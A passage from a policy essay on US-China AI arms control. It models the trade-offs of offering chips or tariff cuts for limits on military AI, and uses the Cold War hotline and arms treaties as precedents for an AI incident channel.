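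If A adds a concession that lowers its own payoff by *c* and raises B's by the same amount, A ends up with 2 − *c* and B with *c* − 1. Both are better off if *c* is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, each gains 0.5.

The deal is fragile. Suppose again that it runs in periods and that one breach ends it. B earns 0.5 in each period if it complies. If it cheats, it keeps its own use while A stops and also collects the concession, for a one-time gain of 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. B does better by complying only if each period has at least a 91 per cent chance of being followed by another, compared with 75 per cent for the even-handed deal described earlier. A should therefore hand over the concession in small instalments that it can stop if B cheats.

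The kind of concession matters too. If A offers advanced AI chips, B's army may use some of them. Suppose A loses an extra 1 as a result. A then gains only if *c* is below 1, but B still needs it to be above 1, so no value of *c* suits both. A tariff cut would be a better concession, because it adds less to B's military power and A may lose less from it than B gains. MacCarthy and Schonander reject trading chips for limits on Chinese open models, and by this reasoning they are probably right about the chips.

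Linking subjects in negotiations has a mixed history. Nixon and Kissinger hoped to tie arms talks to Soviet help in Vietnam and the Middle East, but the war in Vietnam continued for years. In 2021 the Biden administration extended New START for five years without conditions. According to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, some experts had wanted a shorter extension, conditional on talks about Russian weapons that the treaty left out.

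The US-China AI dialogue is already part of trade talks, so the officials in charge could offer tariff concessions in exchange for limits on military uses of AI, if both leaders wanted such limits. Including shutdown rules or an incident channel in the same deal would be a mistake, because neither state needs concessions to agree to those, and a trade dispute over soybeans could end them.

### From hotlines to missile limits

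Supporters of a modest first agreement hope it will lead to deeper limits. Cold War history provides some support for this hope, but the order of the agreements doesn't show that one caused the next.

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* gives the hotline's purpose as reducing the risk of nuclear war through accident, miscalculation or surprise attack. Both governments wanted to reduce that risk despite their other disagreements. Two months later they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But Scoville (1977) writes that they then moved their tests underground and tested at an even higher rate, and he calls the ban an environmental agreement more than an arms control one.

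The first limits on long-range missiles came nine years after the hotline. AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* traces the first push for arms control to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The crisis frightened both leaders and could explain the hotline and the later treaties. Coe and Vaynman's argument about satellites explains the timing of SALT better than trust does.

Sometimes talks on limiting arms improved a more modest agreement. According to FAS, a working group from the SALT delegations negotiated the hotline's 1971 upgrade, which added two satellite circuits. The Incidents at Sea agreement, which barred American and Soviet warships from harassing each other, was signed at the same Moscow summit in May 1972 as SALT I and the ABM Treaty, so it can't have led to them. The two navies kept meeting to review incidents even when relations worsened in the early 1980s,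 but their governments never signed a treaty limiting their surface fleets.

The Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* called the hotline and similar agreements useful but peripheral to the goal of cutting nuclear forces. That is a fair description of what these agreements did on their own, but a channel built for emergencies can also help run a deeper treaty. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to set up centres in both capitals to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and they later used them to send the notifications that the INF and START treaties required. An AI incident channel could similarly carry declarations about data centres or chips.

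An AI channel between the United States and China would first have to survive political disputes. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled or suspended several lines of communication with the United States, including military talks on safety at sea. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Both governments had an interest in avoiding an accidental clash, but Beijing also wanted to be able to show its anger by refusing to talk. The two governments could make such a break in contact less likely by having technical staff run the AI channel and test it every week, so that either side would have to break a routine to stop using it.
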